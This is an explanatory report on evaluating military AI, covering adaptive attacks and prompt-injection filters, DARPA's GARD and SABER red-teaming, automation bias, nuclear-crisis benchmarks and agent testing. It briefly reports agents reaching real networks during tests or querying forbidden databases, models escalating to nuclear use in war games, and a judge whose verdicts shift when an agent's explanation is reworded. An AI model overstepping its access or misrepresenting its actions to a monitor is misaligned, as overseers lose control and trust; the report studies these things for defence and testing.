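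An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how researchers attacked thirteen published defences this way. They read the paper on each defence, hypothesised why the defence might fail, and built an attack to exploit the likely weakness. They got round the defences even though each paper had included its own robustness evaluation. Google researchers warn in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that tests of language models can likewise overestimate security if they use fixed attacks.

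Some defences do well against an adapting attacker. *PromptArmor* (2025) presents a filter for hidden instructions and tests it on the five most successful attack templates from an automated tool, which generated new attacks and improved them according to which ones succeeded. The attack success rate stayed low. This is better evidence than a fixed list of attacks would give, but it covers only one attack tool. A person who knows how the filter works might try something that the tool would never generate.

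Developers can also train a defence against an attacker that adapts to it. *WARD* (2026) does this with a guard for AI agents that browse the web. An attacking program rewrites hidden instructions until it has ten for each site that get past the guard, and the developers use these to update the guard. Testers then need a different attacker for the final test, for the same reason that they keep test pictures out of the training set.

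Testers also need to measure ordinary performance again after each change to a defence, because a detector that no patch can fool is still a poor choice if it misses many more trucks without patches. The National Academies found that accuracy often falls as resistance to attack improves, and that researchers do not understand this trade-off well, even on standard datasets.

### From GARD to SABER

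DARPA created Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences worked only against particular attacks. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. GARD was to develop defences against broad categories of attack and test those defences in realistic scenarios.

The best-documented results of DARPA's GARD programme are tools. According to DARPA's *GARD*, they include the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences, and practice material from Google Research with "test dummies" that represent common approaches to defence. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed where researchers can run defences against known attacks and vary the scenario. The programme also produced APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, six for development and 54 for testing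 (*Segment and Complete*, 2021).

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, its last planned year, and DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Turek called GARD's defences "state-of-the-art", which compares them with other defences but does not show that they would stop a capable enemy. The tools fitted work the AI office was already doing. Jane Pinelis, who then led its work on AI assurance, told a 2022 workshop that the office tested models for resilience to attack and the ability to recover from it, according to the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023).

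GARD concentrated on models, while its successor in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), covers complete systems. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that there are "more areas of vulnerability than just the model", including sensors, data links and the surroundings. SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that acts as the enemy and tries to make a system fail. The team will combine physical, cyber and electronic attacks with attacks on the AI itself.

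*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two nine-month exercises with four experiments each. In the first, the red team will try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a goal. In the second, it will try to make a drone fail reconnaissance or strike missions. Both the vehicle and the drone have several sensors that the red team will have to deal with. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will also receive different amounts of information about the system, to test how much inside knowledge helps.

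Bastian's slides define the red team's effectiveness R as

R = 1 ÷ (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a normalised scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. Suppose a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and the attack cuts this to 10, so P is 0.5. With equal weights, a T of 0.6 and a C of 0.4, R is 2. If the team then halves the time and cost without slowing the vehicle any further, R rises to 3.

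That would exceed the programme's final goal of a 40% improvement, although the attack does no more damage than before. An attack that needs fewer resources is more dangerous, since an enemy can use it more often. But a commander deciding whether to send the vehicle needs to see the three numbers separately, because, depending on the weights, a weak attack can score well if it needs few resources.

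DARPA does not appear to have published results from either exercise, and the contracts are recent. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists an award of about $3.9 million to BAE Systems on 1 February 2026, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Bastian's schedule allows four months of preparation, so if preparation started in February, the team may have completed only two of the eight experiments by October.

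### Smoke, jamming and stickers

An enemy can thwart a drone with smoke, inflatable tanks or radio jamming without knowing anything about its neural network, so sceptics can reasonably ask why anyone would bother to compute a special pattern to fool it. The National Academies found that ordinary cyber threats often outweigh the new attacks on AI, which partly supports this view. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that most demonstrations of these attacks took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model.

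Subtler attacks are worth testing because they may succeed where cruder ones fail. An operator who sees smoke can distrust the detector, but a patch on a vehicle may leave the picture looking normal and the detector's confidence high. Jamming may also become less useful. Bastian describes work to give drones enough AI to complete a mission after losing contact with their human controller. An enemy has more reason to deceive the perception of such a drone.

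There is little public field evidence on either side. Maven's poor results in snow and bad weather suggest that simply obscuring a target can be very effective, but they do not measure the effect of smoke or decoys. A closer test was a joint US, British and Australian trial in South Australia in late 2023, in which Australian scientists simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on robotic ground vehicles (Cooper, 2024, *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*). The account gives no failure rates, so it does not show which attacks worked best. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has practically demonstrated the laboratory attacks in operational settings.

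SABER may not settle the dispute either. It covers cyber and electronic attacks that affect the AI, but not those with only conventional effects, such as cutting a radio link. A fairer comparison would give two red teams the same vehicle, budget and time. One would use only smoke, decoys and jammers, while the other could also attack the AI. If the second team did no better, the Pentagon could reasonably spend less on defending against patches and more on sensors that work through smoke.

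### What a clean result is worth

A single repeatable failure proves that a weakness exists, even if the system's average score is high, and shows the developers what to fix. It does not show how often an enemy could exploit the weakness.

A test that finds no successful attack is much harder to interpret. Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success. A red team that makes 50 attempts has about a 60% chance of finding nothing, while an enemy who makes 500 has a 99% chance of at least one success. Real attackers also learn from each failure instead of picking attempts at random, so even a very long series of failed attacks gives no statistical guarantee against someone with a better idea.

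When a team finds no successful attack, a useful report states how long the team worked, what skills and equipment it had, how much it knew about the system, which attacks it tried and why it stopped. An official can weigh a finding of "no successful attack in two days by three people without access to the model", but can't weigh "the system is secure against adversarial attack" because it leaves out these details.

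Testers can also check the red team by planting weaknesses in a copy of the system before the team starts. If the team finds only two of ten, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist. If it finds nine, a clean result on the real system deserves more confidence, though only for weaknesses like the ones the testers thought to plant.

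## How is the human operator tested together with the machine?

When a person reviews a machine's output before anyone acts on it, the machine's errors affect the mission only if the reviewer misses them too. For example, an adversarial patch that hides a truck from a detector does no harm if the analyst looking at the picture still sees the truck. The reviewer is therefore part of the system, and testers have to measure how often the reviewer fails.

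Suppose a machine labels 1,000 vehicles as friendly or hostile and gets 90% of them right. An operator who catches half of its 100 errors raises the accuracy to 95%. An operator who catches a tenth raises it only to 91%. Operators also overturn some answers that were right, and this can cost more than the errors they catch:

| Machine errors caught | Right answers overturned | Errors left | Team accuracy |
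|---|---|---|---|
| Half | None | 50 | 95% |
| A tenth | None | 90 | 91% |
| Half | 5% | 50 + 45 | 90.5% |
| A tenth | 5% | 90 + 45 | 86.5% |

In the last row, the team does worse than the machine alone. In general,

team error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

where e is the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the operator catches and r the share of its right answers that the operator overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if c ÷ r is greater than (1 − e) ÷ e. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, the operator must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. With a machine that is right 99% of the time, the figure is 99 times, so better machines are harder for a reviewer to improve.

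The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If attacking a friendly vehicle is far worse than letting a hostile one go, a cautious operator can lower the accuracy and still make the system safer. Testers should therefore also calculate the result separately for each kind of error.

### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should prompt doubt. An operator may act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft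 as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Testers cannot tell these faults apart by counting how often operators agree with the machine. Suppose two operators each accept 90% of the advice from a machine that is right 90% of the time. If the first rejects only the incorrect advice, her team is always right, whereas if the second rejects advice at random, his team is right 82% of the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

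To measure that ability, testers deliberately mix wrong advice with right advice, don't tell operators which is which, and record which advice they follow. A review of clinical research, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share fell less for very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

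Researchers have also tested whether fingerprint examiners favour the match the machine ranks first. A fingerprint database returns a list of possible matches, with the closest at the top. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes how the researchers shuffled the list before the examiners saw it, so that a print's position no longer showed how closely it matched. The examiners still spent more time on whichever print came first.

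The number and frequency of planted errors both matter. An operator who catches all of 12 planted errors could still miss up to 22% of them in the long run, by the same formula that applies to a clean run of machine tests. If nearly a third of the suggestions are wrong, operators may become more alert than they would be with a better machine, so the test may overstate how well they catch errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

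### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest experiment using a military scenario, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft in seven or ten seconds each, with some features partly or fully hidden.

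In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described this source as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. They also randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. In a control condition, participants got no recommendation.

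Horowitz and Kahn expected people's reliance on AI to rise and then fall as their background in it increased. They measured background from knowledge, familiarity and experience. As they expected, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those in between, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

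However, the study mainly measured whether people switched answers, not whether they switched to a wrong one. A fall in switching from 25% to 16% could mean that well-informed people judge advice better or that they are more stubborn. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who cannot do the task has little basis for telling good advice from bad, so the study is better evidence about trust than about skilled operators.

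### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had some university education. This time they counted errors, but only in the easier rounds where the AI gave advice. In those rounds, participants could check the answer for themselves.

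Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%, but only about half of the trials contained wrong advice. In those that did, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and views on AI.

Both groups also appear to have rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet their count is 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 expected from 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure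 cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

The difference in automation bias between cadets and civilians is more convincing, although its cause is unclear. Cadets receive training in both AI and military decisions, but they were also better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice compared with 52% for civilians. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier. In the adjusted analysis, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against AI education as the explanation.

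Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. That was sensible given what they knew, but the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. A favourable test report can therefore increase operators' reliance on a system whether or not its performance justifies it.

Experiments on other tasks show the balance between the two faults varies. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering quiz-style questions missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from AI advice, and AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5% of the time. A second model is therefore a poor safeguard if it tends to repeat the operator's mistakes. Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AI, so a unit cannot assume its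 best analysts will be its best reviewers.

### What an operational test should record

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires test plans for AI-enabled systems to include a strategy for evaluating people and machines as a team. Testers must examine how often the system does its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended and how quickly it responds. They must also examine whether users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm.

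The manual lists these measures without pass marks, and one of them is easy to misread. It defines workload as how much work the system can handle, which could rise while the operator becomes overwhelmed. Testers therefore need to record the operator's own workload as well. A practical record would contain at least the following:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | Plant known errors and log each one that the operator corrects |
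| Right answers overturned | Use the same answer key for the machine's correct outputs |
| Time to decide | Log the time from recommendation to decision, and how much of it the operator spends on the original evidence |
| Operator's workload | Vary the number of items per hour, and track missed secondary tasks or physiological signs of strain |
| Whether trust follows accuracy | Compare acceptance rates in conditions where the machine does well and badly |

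For example, suppose a detector is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog. If operators accept 90% of its detections in both conditions, their trust does not match its accuracy, even though 90% looks reasonable in clear weather.

Questionnaires about trust cannot replace these records. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems calls for more than surveys of users' opinions. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, reports that people trusted the aid less as they grew tired or used it for longer, but kept using it just as much. Tired participants were also more confident in their false alarms. The aid did not improve detection when people were alert, but performance with it held steady when they were tired, so daytime testing alone would have shown no benefit.

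Testers should look for different things depending on the operator's role. If the system waits for approval, the guidebook recommends testing whether the display helps people make informed decisions. If the system acts while a person watches, testers should check whether it detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively. Handovers of control need their own tests. In one case the guidebook describes, an uncrewed aircraft with a neural-network controller had passed its mandatory safety checks, but analysts later found that some handover procedures were ambiguous and that the manoeuvre for returning control to a human might be unsafe.

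The guidebook says that measures for human-machine teams are not yet comprehensive or mature. It excludes decision aids that do not physically act, and the 2024 manual excludes generative AI, so neither would cover a language model that recommends targets to a human officer.

### Training, explanations, confidence and forced checks

Training is the most common proposal. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. A better test would train a randomly chosen half of a group of analysts, then give everyone the same planted errors. If training cut the rate of following wrong advice from 18% to 9%, testers would need about 220 independent wrong-advice trials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is a modest experiment for an armed force. One course may not be enough, though, because operators have to keep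 updating their understanding of a system that changes, as Richard and colleagues point out.

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining the machine's reasons to operators helps them spot bad ones. Richard and colleagues report that greater transparency tends to improve awareness and performance, but that explanations can increase over-reliance when they are demanding to read or merely make an answer sound plausible. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that the features of explanations that people trusted differed from those that predicted a correct answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers of X-rays saw the AI's decision and a heatmap of the areas it was based on. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, so the heatmap did not reliably protect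 the people who most needed help.

Displaying well-calibrated confidence can direct an operator's attention to the most likely errors. In the earlier calibration example, the 400 detections with a stated confidence below 80% contained 170 of the 230 errors. An operator who checked only those would examine 74% of the errors by reviewing 40% of the detections. The same rule would have been little use with the Air Force's target-recognition program, because the program was overconfident.

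Forced checks make the operator do something before approving, such as stating the assumptions behind a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts on people who used AI to help them write. People detected errors best when prompted to check assumptions, and did less well when that prompt was combined with a "what if" prompt. This evidence is weak because most differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and writers face less time pressure than targeting staff. Kahn and colleagues cite a broader review that found the most effective designs make people engage critically and verify outputs independently.

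Every participant in the aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, so operators whose screens show the machine's answer first may be easier to mislead than the cadets were. Armed forces could test this cheaply by showing half the operators the recommendation first and the other half the raw picture first.

### Review at high tempo

Good evidence shows that human review can work. In the 18th Airborne Corps test of 2021, analysts working with an error-prone model were more precise than either the model or the analysts alone. Cadets resisted wrong advice in more than nine out of ten trials. A reviewer may also have information that the machine lacks, such as that a friendly convoy is due on a certain road.

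The counterargument is that these conditions do not last in a fast war. The analysts in the 2021 test spent about an hour on their search. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the corps, using the Maven Smart System, later matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This saves a great deal of labor but leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake. Richard and colleagues argue that the amount each officer must review then depends on the system's output, not on the staff's capacity. They add that approval rates rise both because a system gets better and because approving becomes routine. They also say that more automation tends to improve ordinary performance but makes people slower to recover when it fails.

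Human review catches a smaller share of errors when recommendations arrive faster than an officer can check them. Suppose a proper check takes three minutes and catches 80% of errors. At 20 recommendations an hour, the officer can check them all. At 60 an hour, the officer can check only a third and catches about 27% of the errors. At 160 an hour, the officer catches 10% and performs like the weaker operator in the first example, despite being as skilled and careful as before.

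Procedures can have the same effect. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the automated settings in the Patriot missile accidents of 2003. Training individual operators to be sceptical will do little if their orders are to trust the machine. A legal requirement for human judgment also does not ensure that operators have time to exercise it.

Approval rates can't settle this argument. If officers approve 99% of recommendations, the machine may be right 99% of the time, or the officers may have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it, which helps, but those records don't show how many errors officers approved. Testers can count missed errors if they plant the errors themselves. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes measuring how often people override planted errors, along with the time and effort they spend on checking.

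In the deciding test, the same staff would work full shifts at several tempos, up to the one they expect in war, while testers planted errors about as often as the machine makes real ones. Twenty planted errors at each tempo would be enough to tell an operator who catches half from one who catches a tenth. If testers take six or more catches as a sign of the better operator, they will misjudge the weaker one about 1% of the time and the better one about 2%, assuming the errors are independent. With a machine that is right 99% of the time, 20 errors means about 2,000 recommendations, or 33 hours of work at 60 an hour. Testers should run this in an exercise, where nobody can act on a planted target.

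They can then compare c ÷ r with (1 − e) ÷ e at each tempo. If c ÷ r is still the larger of the two at wartime speed, review is reducing errors. If it is smaller, commanders can slow the tempo, add reviewers or hold the machine to the standard it would have to meet without a reviewer.

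## How are language models and AI agents evaluated for military and intelligence work?

In the earlier examples, testers could check the system's output against a correct answer, because a picture either contains a missile launcher or it doesn't. They have no single correct answer to check against when an intelligence officer asks a language model to summarise forty reports, or a planner asks it for ways to resupply an island. Two good summaries may have almost no sentences in common, and a bad summary can read as well as a good one.

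The same model may both summarise reports and rank targets. Good results on one task are weak evidence of how well it will do the other, so testers need to evaluate each use separately.

Answers also vary between runs, because a language model normally chooses each word partly at random. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a tester who asks the same question five times has about a one-in-three chance of never seeing that answer.

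A model is more likely to have been trained on test questions if they are public, because developers use huge amounts of web text that may include the questions and their answers. Suppose a model has memorised 30 questions in a set of 100 and can work out 60% of the rest. It will score 72% on that test but only 60% on new questions. Testers can look for this gap by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the scores. They can also keep the test secret, but then outsiders cannot check the quality of the questions.

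### Questions about doctrine

*SALUTE* (2026) describes a defence question set with eight tasks, some on military doctrine (official guidance on how forces operate) and some on news. The questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and a second language model marks the open-ended answers against a reference answer. The team also adapted a model for defence, called Salute-LLM, which scored higher than two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on all eight tasks in both formats.

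The result shows that adapting a model can help with questions like these, but it is weaker evidence that the model is ready for staff work, partly because the same team built both the model and the test. Multiple choice also makes the task easier, since a model may select a good plan that it would not have generated.

A model can also fail by declining to answer. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) presents three test sets to measure such refusals. A program first searches the answers for typical refusal phrases, and a language model then judges only the answers that contain them. When the team used the judge alone, the judge marked many complete answers as refusals or evasions, which would have overstated how often the tested model failed to answer.

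### Nuclear decisions with no right answer

Foreign policy questions often have no agreed answer, so testers can measure only what a model tends to recommend. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) does this with 151 scenarios written by two experts in international relations. In 76, a nuclear-armed state in a crisis can avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The others concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to start one.

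The team varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order. The effective sample is smaller than the total of about 380,000 answers because answers to versions of the same scenario tend to be alike, like frames from one drone flight. The team therefore sensibly treated the scenario as the unit of analysis.

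In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these answers chose threats. The average was 31% when North Korea was the acting state, compared with 10% for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect reasonable advice, since nuclear doctrines differ, but the study cannot separate that from bias.

| Model | Crisis prompts with the same answer in all five runs | Crisis prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
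|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Across all models, all five answers matched on 43% of crisis prompts, and at least four matched on 67%. Even a model that gives its usual answer 85% of the time would give five matching answers on only 44% of prompts, but it would give at least four on about 84%. The models were therefore probably consistent on some prompts and close to random on others.

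Consistent answers are not necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Jensen and colleagues have published all 151 of their scenarios, so others can repeat the test. A developer could also use the scenarios to train a later model to answer them with restraint, without changing what it recommends in other situations.

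### Crisis games

Other researchers let models play out a crisis over many turns. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024. All the models they tested escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. Both studies used models that are now well out of date.

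Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different, from 30 options between surrender and full nuclear war.

Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one and notified only the side whose action it had replaced.

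At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. GPT-5.2 used these weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Against other models, it won none of four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games by chance only about 3% of the time. But Payne acknowledges that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so something else in those scenarios could have caused the change.

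Some of the more dramatic results also depend on the rules. Models reached full nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of force and the accident rule raised it. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may explain some of the erratic play that Payne attributes to Gemini's "personality".

Different test designs can produce almost opposite results. In the geopolitical scenarios of *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models could negotiate, match the other side or escalate, and they escalated once in more than 700 decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a single decision in a board game where only their side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate and launching always won. Because launching was the best move, the game's launch rate is a poor estimate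 of what a model would advise a general, but the game is a reasonable way to compare conditions, such as reasoning in Japanese instead of English.

### Would the same model give dangerous advice to real staff?

None of these studies tested whether a model that escalates in a game also gives more aggressive advice to staff officers. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) claims only that such experiments can test ideas cheaply. It cautions that they cannot replace experiments with people and that the results do not directly generalise to states.

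There are good reasons to doubt that a model's behaviour in Payne's game predicts how it will perform in military staff work. In the game, the model plays a head of state who is trying to win, while staff officers usually want a model to do something narrower. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. A tester would learn more about that use by checking a sample of the targets than by watching Claude play a head of state.

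Models can rank differently even on closely related questions. In Jensen and colleagues' study, GLM and Gemini both declined to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time, but only GLM was among the most forceful models in a crisis.

Games are still useful for deciding what to test. Real staffs work to deadlines, so anyone who gives them GPT-5.2 should check whether its advice changes when time is short. To test whether the models that escalate most in games also produce the most aggressive plans, researchers could randomly assign several models to staff teams in an exercise and ask officers to grade the plans without knowing which model each team had used. With eight models, the rank correlation between escalation in games and aggressiveness of plans would have to exceed about 0.74 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

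### Invented facts

Language models can produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Testers measure how often this happens by asking short questions with known answers. They also ask about things that do not exist, such as a made-up regiment, to see whether the model responds with "I don't know."

A War on the Rocks article cites HalluLens, a test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions and invented answers about non-existent things up to 94% of the time. The article does not name the models, so these figures are more useful as a reason to test a particular model than for predicting its performance.

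The result also depends on how testers count the questions that a model declines to answer. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 30 wrong, while another answers 40 and gets 20 wrong. The second model makes fewer false statements, but half of its answers are wrong, compared with 30 percent of the first model's. An intelligence officer needs both figures, because the officer will see only the answers.

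Short questions mainly test how well a model recalls its training data, but military systems can also supply documents for the model to use. Testers should therefore include questions whose answers are not in the documents. They should also check that each report the model cites exists and supports the model's claims about it.

### Who marks free text?

Experts are well suited to marking open answers, but they are slow and do not always agree. One expert spending a minute on each answer would need more than 6,300 hours to mark 380,000 answers.

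Jensen and colleagues tried expert marking on a small scale. They reran some prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option and let the models write their own recommendations. The two experts who had written the scenarios then reviewed the 136 responses independently and blind. Forty responses proposed an alternative, and each expert matched each alternative to the original option it most resembled. At least one expert picked the model's usual earlier answer for 28 of the 40, and both did for 20.

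The experts therefore agreed on whether a proposal matched the model's usual answer in 32 of the 40 cases, or 80%. Two people who said "match" at random, at the same overall rate, would have agreed on about 52%. The experts did clearly better than chance, but they still disagreed on one case in five in a fairly simple sorting task.

Their review also exposed a weakness in the original arms control questions, which made models choose between cooperating and not cooperating. All 14 responses that rejected these options proposed cooperating on conditions, so the 70% figures for GLM and Gemini may overstate their opposition to arms control.

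A language model can act as a judge, marking answers far more cheaply than experts can. But in an August 2026 review of agent testing, Richard and colleagues cite evidence that a judge's verdicts can change when someone rewords the marking instructions without changing their meaning. In another study, rewriting an agent's explanation while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using these judges to explore results and decide what needs a closer look, but not to certify a system. Testers can measure a judge's error rate by having experts mark a random sample of the same answers.

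Evaluation also requires deciding what score is good enough. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that armed forces should hold these models to the risk thresholds that already apply to safety-critical and defence systems. They reject average human performance as a substitute because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Their argument is persuasive when a model's output leads directly to the use of force. For a model that drafts summaries, comparing its work with the usual staff's is still useful, since an officer has to choose between the two.

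### An agent that takes fifty steps

An AI agent uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, calling on tools such as databases and keeping notes in memory. If each step succeeds with probability p, and any error ruins the task, then

chance of completing n steps = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time. To complete 50 steps without an error 95% of the time, it would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

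The formula can be too pessimistic because agents can notice and correct their mistakes. It can also be too optimistic if checking introduces new ones. The earlier formula for a machine with a human reviewer gives the errors left per step, with the agent now reviewing its own work. For an agent that starts with 99% of its steps right, the results are:

| Errors corrected | Correct steps spoiled | Chance of completing 50 steps |
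|---|---|---|
| None | None | 61% |
| 80% | None | 90% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 71% |
| 80% | 1% | 55% |

In the last row, the agent would do better if it never checked its work. Testers can estimate both shares by planting errors at known steps and observing what the agent does next. They also need to record whether a correction came in time, since an agent cannot take back a message it has already sent to another headquarters.

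Errors may also cluster. If an agent misreads the order in 1% of tasks, gets every step of those tasks wrong, and makes no other mistakes, it gets 99% of its steps right and completes 99% of its tasks. At the other extreme, if no task contained more than one error, an agent with the same 99% accuracy per step would complete only half of its 50-step tasks.

A per-step score is therefore a poor predictor of how often an agent will complete the whole task. Testers should run complete tasks repeatedly, and on an isolated network, because some agents have reached real networks during tests. They should examine the steps as well as the result. An agent can reach a sensible recommendation after querying a forbidden database or relying on an outdated report, and a tester who grades only the recommendation will miss the error.

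### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard and colleagues examined how well existing test methods suit agents in military command and control. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then identified eight assumptions behind these practices and sorted them into four groups:

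| Group | What ordinary tests assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent creates new sequences of actions as it works |
| Specifiability | Testers know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which sources to search |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems stay the same | New ones can join after approval |
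| Stability | Repeated runs are independent draws from one stable process | Early differences affect every later step, and memory can carry over between runs |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | The agent changes its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | A component behaves in the full system as it did alone | Agents exchange free text that no specification covers |
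| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can stop it in time | The system is opaque, changes over time and leaves less time to intervene |

Testers find it especially hard to detect when an agent has the wrong goal. An agent that moves a unit because it misinterpreted the commander produces the same output as one that correctly moves the unit in response to new intelligence.

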